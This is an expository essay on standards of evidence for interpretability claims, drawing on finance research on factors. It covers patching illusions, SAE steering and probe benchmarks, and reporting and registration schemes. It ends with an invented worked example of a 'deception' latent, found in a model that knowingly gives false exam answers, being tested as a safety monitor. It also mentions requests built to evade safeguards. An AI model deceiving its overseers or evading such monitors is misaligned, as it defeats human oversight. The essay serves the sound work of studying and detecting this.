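Patching along a direction $v$ replaces the activation's component along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. To find $v$, researchers can use distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching it changes the model's output in the intended way. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can produce the intended change even if the network never uses that direction.

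Their toy network has three hidden units, which take the values $(x, 0, x)$ for an input $x$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals $x$. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero, so only the third carries the signal.

Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third unit would give the same output, but this patch leaves the third unit unchanged. It uses the difference between the inputs in the first unit, which does not affect the output, to change the second unit, which does affect the output but is normally 0. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

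Makelov and colleagues then looked for it in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. The model needs information about whether the repeated name came first or second, and earlier work had found that attention heads supply it. They trained one direction inside a feed-forward block, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A reduction of 100% means the patch eliminated the preference on average.

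| Patched | Fall in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can reach the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

One trained direction in the feed-forward block had a large effect, even though the whole block had no effect of the expected sign. The block has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations don't affect its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared, as would happen if the direction had been taking information from them.

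### The reply from Stanford

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the results are facts about the geometry of networks, not illusions, and that the test for an illusion would also reject good directions.

Their example is the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, is the sum of a part with no effect on the output, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the good direction looks illusory.

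That calculation uses a vector of length 0.45, whereas the patching formula requires a length of 1. At length 1, the remainder moves the output to 5. The remainder of the illusory direction does the same, because the toy network has a single output and the two remainders point the same way. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction between faithful and illusory directions is artificial there, since rotating the hidden units would exchange their roles. In GPT-2, the block passes on 768 numbers, so the two remainders need not point the same way.

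Wu and colleagues also object that finding a direction that switches 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing. In their own experiments, directions in the feed-forward block switched about 4% of answers and directions in the residual stream about 70%, which matches the original results. They add that a percentage fall in preference can exaggerate a trivial change. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half.

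The second objection is correct but fits this case poorly. GPT-2's average preference for the right name corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1. A 46.7% fall in the log odds reduces these to roughly 6.5 to 1, a substantial change even though GPT-2 still favors the right name. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with effects of this size could together reverse the answer.

Both teams accept that the patch changes the output. A dormant pathway is enough to support the claim that someone can control the model through this direction, but the weak effect of the whole block is strong evidence against the claim that the model uses the direction to keep track of names. Comparing the effect of a direction with that of the whole component containing it takes little work, though backup routes can also hide the effect of a whole component.

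Wu and colleagues also point out that, for factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way can end up inserting one particular answer, and it would probably fail on any other fact. Trained directions, like trained probes, therefore need to be tested on new data.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

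Distributed alignment search can also test a whole hypothesised algorithm. For the two names, the algorithm might first determine whether the order is "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to", then choose the other name. The researcher trains a map that converts activations into new coordinates, some of which should hold the word order. The researcher then swaps those coordinates between two sentences, converts the result back into activations, and checks whether the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange accuracy.

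Researchers usually restrict the map to rotations. Without some such restriction, passing the test is no evidence that a network uses the proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task.

Two of the assumptions explain why. If no two inputs produce the same activations at a layer, the activations identify the input, and a flexible enough map can look up any fact about it. If every possible answer also has some activation that produces it, the map can insert whichever activation gives the answer the algorithm requires, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

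The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, flexible maps reached nearly 100% interchange accuracy on the task with two names, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout the largest model's training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Running the same search on a randomised network would expose this problem.

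A stricter test on new data would do the same. The maps had worked on new sentences, but those sentences could contain names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on entirely different names, accuracy was low. In practice, even flexible maps do not fit every algorithm. For one hypothesised algorithm for a simpler task, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every map they tried, although they suspect that a larger map would have succeeded.

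The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, which suggests that they were detecting something the model had learned. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map can learn part of a task. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. A researcher who uses a flexible map has to show what it adds over a simple one and that it still works on names it was not trained on.

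### Returns after trading costs

Economists also have a blunter test of a factor, which is whether an investor could make money from it. Every trade costs something, mainly because of the bid-ask spread, the small difference between what buyers pay and what sellers receive.

Suppose a factor earns 0.40% a month, and each month the investor has to replace 20% of the stocks held and 20% of the stocks sold short. If the spread is 1%, replacing a position costs 1% of its value. The monthly cost is 2 × 20% × 1%, or 0.40%, which cancels the entire return.

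Andrew Chen and Mihail Velikov made this calculation for 204 anomalies in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* (2023). They subtracted spreads and accounted for the fall in returns after publication and for the modern era of electronic trading. The average anomaly then had an expected return of 0.04% a month, and the strongest had at most about 0.10% after an adjustment for data mining. Combining many anomalies gave around 0.50%. They left out some costs, such as large orders moving the price against the buyer.

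These figures are consistent with Chen's earlier finding that most published factors are real. The return existed in the price data, but investors could not collect most of it. Trading costs may explain why some factors lasted, since nobody could profit from the trades that would have eliminated them.

### Steering with SAEs and with prompts

Steering a model with a feature involves no trading costs, but other methods may achieve the same result. Someone who wants a model to mention baseball can strengthen a baseball latent or ask for it in the prompt. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and other Stanford researchers, several of whom had also written the reply to Makelov and colleagues, released AxBench to compare such methods.

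AxBench tests steering by giving a model ordinary instructions while pushing it towards a concept. A language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/r_1 + 1/r_2 + 1/r_3},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but an answer about nothing except baseball that ignores the instruction gets nothing. A separate test measures how well each method detects the concept in text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

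The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added parameters. The difference in averages is the direction from the mean activation on texts without the concept to the mean on texts with it.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA | – | 0.62 |
| Difference in averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
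| SAE latent, using its existing label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

The existing labels account for most of the poor detection. AxBench took its concepts from automatic labels of SAE latents, so the detection score of 0.70 means that many labels described their latents poorly. Choosing latents with labelled examples almost closed the detection gap but did not improve steering, so a latent that detects a concept well may still be a poor way to produce it.

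Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on the wrong latents. They labelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag. They then discarded rare tags, as well as latents that were unlikely, by a separate score, to influence the output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent, using cross-validation so that they never chose and scored a strength on the same answer.

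With this procedure, SAE steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but scored below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen set most of their thresholds using one layer and seven of the forums, which left another layer and four forums for testing whether the procedure worked elsewhere.

The result shows that some latents steer well, which the averages in AxBench had obscured. It is weaker evidence about SAEs in general, because Jørgensen and Hansen searched for concepts that their latents could handle, whereas AxBench fixed its concepts before testing each method. The LoRA score they use for comparison was also measured on AxBench's concepts rather than the ones they selected. A user who needs a particular concept may find no suitable latent. Even so, when Jørgensen and Hansen left out the filter for influence on the output, the latents still mostly produced the topics given in their labels.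 The labels were based on the latents' activity on existing posts, so steering new text is an independent test of them.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested detection more broadly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). On 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, they compared probes trained on a small set of SAE latents with five standard methods trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They also tested conditions in which SAEs might be expected to help, namely few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test texts of a different kind from the training texts.

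SAE probes outperformed the standard methods on some datasets, as they would by chance in so many comparisons. To account for this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each dataset using validation data and scored it on separate test data. Adding SAE probes to the available methods did not consistently improve results over the standard methods alone. Like a spanning regression, this test measures what SAEs add to known tools, not just whether they work.

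SAEs also initially seemed useful for finding mislabelled examples and accidental patterns in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues then found that simpler methods based on ordinary probes could achieve similar results.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar negative result in March 2025. The team tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including new kinds of requests designed to evade a model's safeguards. A linear probe on the raw activations performed almost perfectly, even on the new kinds. A single SAE latent could not fit the training examples well. A probe on about 20 latents fit them well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds of requests. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half of that gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

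### Whether losing makes a feature less real

One view is that these contests measure only usefulness, because the baselines have advantages unrelated to how the network represents a concept. An ordinary probe learns from labelled examples of the task on which it is scored. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair competitor because it draws on everything a model learned about following instructions. A latent might correspond exactly to one step in the network's computation and still give poor control over the network's behaviour, because a backup route compensates or other latents carry the rest of the concept.

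Chanin's audit supports this view, since a perfect dictionary scored lower than some imperfect ones on one benchmark. A real feature can therefore score lower than something less accurate when the test measures a quality other than accuracy. Similarly, in finance, a real factor's returns can vanish after trading costs.

The opposing view is that a real feature should work for the tasks its label implies. If a latent represents harmful intent, it should fire on harmful requests in an unfamiliar style, and it should outperform a probe on new data, since the probe could have learned accidents of the training set. DeepMind found that a linear probe did better on new data. The probe's success also shows that the information was present in a simple form, so the SAE's failure can't be explained by the network lacking the concept. This is evidence against the claim that a few latents in those dictionaries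 captured harmful intent as the network represents it, though they may represent something narrower.

The two views conflict less when the claim is specific. Suppose a latent is labelled "baseball". If a prompt is better at making the model write about baseball, that is hardly evidence against the label, because the label doesn't imply that the latent is the best way to steer the model. But if the latent misses half of all passages about baseball, that is strong evidence against the label, even if no baseline does better. A baseline matters to the truth of a claim mainly when it shows that success was possible. If a probe detects the missed passages from the same activations, the passages were not too ambiguous to recognise, and the latent's label is too broad.

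Trading costs are an imperfect analogy for baselines, because an economist subtracts trading costs from the return that defines the factor, whereas a baseline is another way to achieve the same goal. The comparison with prompting is more like asking whether an investor should bother with a factor when a cheap index fund earns more. A safety team choosing a monitor should use whichever method catches the most harmful requests at an acceptable cost. A researcher who wants to know how the model recognises those requests would still have to intervene on the winning probe's direction.

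## What a claimed feature should have to show

How much evidence a feature needs depends on what someone claims about it, so any standard must start with the claim. Interpretability researchers have proposed several such standards, while economists have spent longer building the public records that let others check a claim.

### Six items to report

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a simplified model that should answer questions about the network, such as what it would output if a researcher set one component to zero. For an explanation $e$ and a chosen collection of questions $\mu$, the error is

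$$L(e) = E_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e)\big],$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two answers are. Researchers are free to choose the questions, the kinds of explanation they will consider and the measure of error. Once they have chosen, it is a matter of fact which explanations have the smallest error. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report six things:

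1. **Target:** the behaviour, the inputs and the three choices above.
2. **Residual error:** how badly the chosen explanation still answers the questions. If even the best circuit does badly, a circuit may be the wrong kind of explanation.
3. **Identifiability:** whether the evidence supports one explanation or several. If it supports several, the researcher should report them all.
4. **Uncertainty:** how much the result varies with the inputs, seeds and analysis choices.
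5. **Nulls:** how the result compares with random networks, shuffled labels or similar controls.
6. **Scope:** whether the claim is about description, prediction or cause, and which alternatives remain.

The network with two interchangeable routes shows why the third item matters. If a researcher tests it only by ablating everything outside a proposed circuit, three circuits fit, and the report should list them all. Dropping a question would not help, because every explanation that answered all the questions perfectly would still answer the rest, and others might too.

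Most of the six items require little extra computation. Shuffling labels or rotating activations takes at most one extra run of the network, and researchers can resample activations they have already stored. Exploratory work is exempt. But the items set no pass mark, and a researcher can still choose a target that favours a preferred explanation, as long as the report discloses the choice.

### Thresholds fixed before the analysis

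In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) decided in advance on four pass marks that an explanation of a small transformer had to meet. The transformer has about 104,000 parameters and reads strings of three kinds of bracket.

| What the bar compares | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the explanation and the network | Divergence below 0.0001 | Missed, at 1.74 times the limit |
| Their weights, after alignment | Squared difference below 0.001 | Passed |
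| Predicted and measured effects of patching a component | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed |
| Predicted and measured damage from ablating a component | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed |

As McCann points out, the three passes are almost uninformative. The explanation was the trained network itself, slightly simplified and with its parts labelled, so the weights matched by construction. For the correlations, McCann had planned to predict the effects of ablation from gradients, but those predictions correlated negatively with the measured effects in three of five networks, and the best correlation was 0.59. McCann then switched to a method whose predictions equal the effects of ablation by a mathematical identity, so it could hardly fail, even with the pass mark still at 0.99.

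The pass marks became informative when McCann applied the explanation to networks trained from other seeds, where the correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69. McCann investigated this failure and found that the networks held similar information in rotated coordinates. An SAE trained on one network reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess would, but a single fitted rotation brought its explained variance to within 0.025 of what an SAE achieved on the network it was trained on. A plan should therefore fix the method as well as the pass marks, and include at least one case in which the explanation could fail.

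### Guidelines that researchers can revise

Lan and colleagues begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their experiments were not comparable. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms and failed attempts at any time. Users would also propose guidelines, debate them using the posted experiments, and revise them collectively, as on Wikipedia. The platform would record which assumptions each claim depends on and would flag every claim that relied on a refuted assumption.

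Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to be minimal, like the reporting rules that biologists use for experiments on gene activity. They warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should trust the system before people have tested it. The system's main weakness is that it needs many volunteers, whom Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited. They hope that public portfolios of reviews will give researchers a career reason to take part.

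### What finance built

Small teams built finance's main shared resources. Chen and Zimmermann published code and data for their 319 characteristics and compared each result with the original paper's.

| Evidence in the original paper | Characteristics | Result when rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly significant | 161 | 98% had t-statistics above 1.96 |
| Mixed | 44 | The average t-statistic was about 2 |
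| Not significant | 114 | – |

The original t-statistics explained 82% of the variation in the reproduced ones, so journals had mostly reported the calculations correctly, regardless of later returns.

Public files also make errors easier to find. In October 2024, Chen and Zimmermann corrected a predictor that had used information too early, after a reader at the University of Gothenburg spotted the mistake. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen keep a public library of their factors. In *Data Updated Through December 2025*, capellini announced that a bug had cut off the library's market returns at December 2023 and that the files now ran two years longer.

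Shared data also changed what economists argue about. Chen used 205 predictors in the open dataset to estimate the share of factors that are false. Chib and colleagues didn't have to rebuild Jensen and colleagues' factors before questioning how many of them are distinct.

### Logs of what researchers tried

A library of published factors still leaves out the tests that failed. Harvey (2017), in *The Scientific Outlook in Financial Economics*, cites unreported tests as one reason many published results will not last. Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018), in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, ask investment researchers to record every model and variable they try. Their protocol also covers the reason for the research, the choice of data, testing on new data, changes in the market, complexity, and whether managers reward good research or only good results.

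The log should include what researchers planned to try as well as what they tried. Suppose a researcher tests the first of 20 variables on a list, finds that it works, and stops. Another tests the same list in a different order and reaches that variable last. The first would report one test and the second 20, although the evidence for the variable is identical.

Arnott and colleagues also show why testing on new data cannot replace a log. They describe a strategy that buys stocks with S as the third letter of their ticker symbol and shorts those with U. It performed well from 1963 to 1988 and better from 1989 to 2015, earning nearly 6% a year that known factors did not explain. If someone tries 3,000 independent worthless strategies, about 150 will pass a 5% test in the first period, and about four of those will pass in the same direction in the second. New texts likewise don't rule out chance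 results when a researcher tests hundreds of latents on them and reports only the few that pass.

### Testing the standard itself

Arnott and colleagues support their protocol with an analogy to pilots' checklists, not a trial. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, tested a similar kind of standard in simulations, each with five real strategies among 40 candidates. Zheng compared three ways of choosing: taking the strategy with the best record, taking it only if a weighted coin flip allowed, and taking the best strategy that passed four statistical checks. The coin was weighted so that the second method adopted strategies as rarely as the third.

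When the real strategies had an expected t-statistic of 1.44, the best record belonged to a worthless strategy 24% of the time. The coin flip was wrong in 20% of the cases where it adopted a strategy. The checks adopted a strategy in only about 19 of 400 simulations but made no mistakes. If they had been no better than picking the best record, the probability of 19 correct choices in a row would have been about 0.5%. The checks did worse on even weaker signals, where 40% of the few strategies they adopted were worthless, although Zheng writes in the abstract that false discoveries there were eliminated. For expected t-statistics above 2.5, the best record was almost always right, so the checks mainly caused missed opportunities.

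An earlier version of the checks rejected every candidate, including planted real strategies with a t-statistic of 4, because it did not subtract the market's return. Without the planted strategies, the candidates would have looked poor. None of the 248 latents passed Ma and colleagues' tests for reasoning features, and it is similarly unclear whether the problem was the latents or the tests. Researchers could test standards for features on artificial data or on networks compiled by Tracr, where they know the right answers.

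### What a register of features would record

Researchers could combine these ideas in a public register of claimed features. The table suggests what each entry would contain.

| Field | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The label and the kinds of text it covers | Stops the meaning from shifting after a test |
| Location | The network version, layer, dictionary and vector | Lets others run the feature |
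| Search | Every concept and latent tried, with all the scores | Shows how much luck could explain |
| Plan | Tests, nulls and pass marks, with the date | Separates predictions from later explanations |
| Results | "Supported", "contradicted", "not detected" or "invalid" for each planned test | Keeps failures visible |
| Dependencies | The datasets, labels and other claims it relies on | Shows what to recheck after a correction |

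The results field adapts Zheng's distinction between evidence against a candidate and a test too weak to detect it. The search field would need little storage, since one score for each of 32,768 latents takes about 130 kilobytes.

Registering a plan in advance is less convincing when data are easy to get. An economist who registers a prediction about the next ten years of returns cannot look at them first, but an interpretability researcher can run the test in minutes and then register a plan they already know will succeed. To prevent this, someone else could write the test texts after the registration date, or the researcher could make predictions about a network that its developer has not yet released.

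Outsiders cannot check claims about commercial models without access to the activations. Researchers may also want to keep a deception feature private, so that nobody trains a later network against it. In such cases, researchers could publish the plan and results in the register while a trusted group holds the vector.

### The case for looking before measuring

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a 2024 essay from Anthropic, Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability is too young to rely mainly on standard measurements. In a mature field, researchers know the rival hypotheses and can often find one number that distinguishes between them. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether "feature" is a sensible unit. A team can measure something carefully and learn little, because nobody has established that the measure tracks the property of interest. In one example from Olah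 and Jermyn's own group, a new way of training dictionaries had better summary scores, but when the researchers inspected the features, they found that the scores were misleading.

"Reflections on Qualitative Research" proposes looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern too detailed to be noise or a product of the measuring method. Its main example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope. The drawings would be convincing even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull objects and left them out, so a correction for multiple testing would add nothing. The paper also acknowledges that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

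Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who helped create AxBench, responded in 2026. Potts sympathises with much of the argument but thinks that a lack of benchmarks makes it harder for new ideas to succeed. Without them, well-known groups get attention whatever their results, while outsiders have no agreed way to show that their method is better. Potts cites Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program in linguistics, which is still a "program" after more than 30 years. Potts shares the worry that benchmarks encourage people to refine old ideas, but thinks researchers can keep replacing the benchmarks, since the AxBench team built theirs in a few months on a small budget.

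In Chanin's audit, one popular benchmark gave better dictionaries lower scores at some settings, which supports Olah and Jermyn's concern. But in the study of BERT neurons, random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so inspection can easily mislead too. Olah and Jermyn's test partly covers this, because it requires the structure to come from the network and not from another source, such as the input. Checking this usually means also looking at a random direction or a random network. Researchers can reasonably skip the check while deciding what to study, but not when they claim to have found something in the network.

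### The cost of a missed finding

Strict standards also discard real findings. Arnott and colleagues note that rejecting every strategy is an easy way to avoid all false positives. Harvey and Liu (2020), in *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, set the threshold according to how many misses a user would accept for each false discovery. Alpha Architect reports that the best thresholds in the paper's examples were between 2.0 and 3.0. Harvey and Liu also simulated a well-known test of whether any mutual funds have skilled managers. Even when 2% of funds truly outperformed, by an average of 10.66% a year, the test found no skill 86.9% of the time.

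A simplified calculation shows how costs affect the threshold. It is not Harvey and Liu's method, which relies on resampling. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 latents track deception. Their z-scores average $m = 3$, the other 9,900 average zero, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If accepting a useless latent costs $C_F$ and missing a real one costs $C_M$, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

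$$z^* = \frac{m}{2} + \frac{1}{m}\ln\left(\frac{C_F}{C_M} \times \frac{9{,}900}{100}\right).$$

| Relative costs | Threshold | Useless latents accepted | Real latents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 100 times as much | 1.50 | 665 | 7 |
| Both cost the same | 3.03 | 12 | 51 |
| A false discovery costs 100 times as much | 4.57 | 0.02 | 94 |

A team searching for early signs of deception might choose the lowest threshold, because each useless latent wastes only some reading time, while missing a real one could leave a serious problem undetected. A company that wants to assure a regulator that a latent will reveal deception should choose the highest, because accepting a useless latent would create false confidence. Missing 94 real ones matters less, since the company may need only one that works.

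More data can make this choice easier. With four times as many texts, the average z-score of the real latents doubles to 6. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold then produces only about one of each.

### Four grades of claim

The grades below are a synthesis of evidence from both fields, not an existing standard. Each grade allows a stronger claim than the one before and requires more evidence.

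| Grade | What the researcher may claim | Required evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory observation | This latent fired on these texts | The exact latent; the number searched; a random sample of the texts that activate it, as well as the strongest |
| Reliable correlate | It tracks the concept on named kinds of text | A better score than the best latent in each of at least 20 null draws; success on fresh texts; a decay ratio of at least 0.5 on a new kind of text; a counterpart in most retrained SAEs; information that the words alone do not provide |
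| Causal component | The network uses it to produce a named behaviour | All the evidence for a reliable correlate; a registered prediction about interventions; larger effects than similar random latents; a comparison with the whole component; agreement across at least 90% of specifications; a list of the explanations that remain |
| Basis for a safety decision | People can rely on it for a named decision | All the evidence for a reliable correlate; error rates low enough for the costs involved; performance at least as good as the best simple method; independent tests, including attempts to evade it; new tests after each update to the network |

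A monitor only has to detect the behaviour, so it can be a basis for a safety decision without being a causal component. If the decision involves removing or strengthening the latent, the causal evidence is also necessary. The same grades apply to claims about clusters and subspaces.

The pass marks are untested starting points. Researchers could adjust them by planting real and fake features in artificial networks, as Zheng did with strategies, and counting how many of each kind reach each grade.

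### A deception latent that stops at the second grade

Suppose researchers record a model answering exam questions. In 1,000 transcripts it knowingly gives a false answer, and in another 1,000 it answers honestly. They score every latent in an SAE by the probability that a deceptive transcript activates it more strongly than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance. The best latent scores 0.91, and they label it "deception". All the results in this example are invented.

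| Evidence | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latents searched | Report the number | 32,768 |
| Null draws that match the latent | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Decay ratio on sales negotiations | At least 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Retrained SAEs with a counterpart | More than 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Specifications that agree | At least 90% | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Margin over an ordinary probe | At least zero | −27 percentage points |

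The latent counts as an **exploratory observation** once the researchers report the size of the search and read a random sample of the texts that activate it. Some of these texts are stories in which a character lies, so the label may be too narrow or wrong for fiction.

To test it as a **reliable correlate**, they randomise the network's layers 20 times, train a new SAE each time, and repeat the whole search. The best latents from these searches average 0.70, and none exceeds 0.74, so the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The original latent scores 0.90 on fresh exam transcripts. On sales negotiations it scores 0.79 and the null latents average 0.65, which gives a decay ratio of

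$$\frac{0.79 - 0.65}{0.91 - 0.70} = 0.67.$$

A classifier that uses only the words scores 0.72 on the negotiations, and adding the latent raises the score to 0.82. The latent therefore passes, but the claim covers only exam answers and sales negotiations.

For a **causal component**, the researchers register a prediction that removing the latent will reduce deception more than removing any one of 95% of equally active latents. They test it with three replacement values, two measures of deception and four kinds of situation, for 24 specifications in total. The prediction succeeds in all six specifications with exam questions, four of the six with sales negotiations, and three of the remaining 12, so the latent fails this grade. The register should record the wider causal claim as "not detected", because backup routes could be hiding the latent's effect.

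The researchers may now want to claim that the network uses the latent only when it answers exam questions. Under Arnott and colleagues' rule against reusing test data, they would have to test this claim on new exam questions, because they got the idea from the old ones.

The latent also fails as a **basis for a safety decision**, in this case as a monitor. When the researchers set it to flag 1% of honest messages, it caught 41% of deceptive messages in unfamiliar situations, while an ordinary probe caught 68%.

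The latent may still help in a search. If one message in 10,000 is deceptive, about one alarm in 245 will be real, which investigators might accept if they have no other examples to study. But the latent misses 59% of deceptive messages, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model is honest.

The ordinary probe is better, but it would not justify an assurance either. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of deceptive messages, researchers would need it to catch about 300 independent deceptive messages without a miss, because a monitor that misses 1% would catch 299 in a row with probability $0.99^{299}$, or about 0.05. Those messages would also have to resemble the deception people worry about, and staged exam answers might not.
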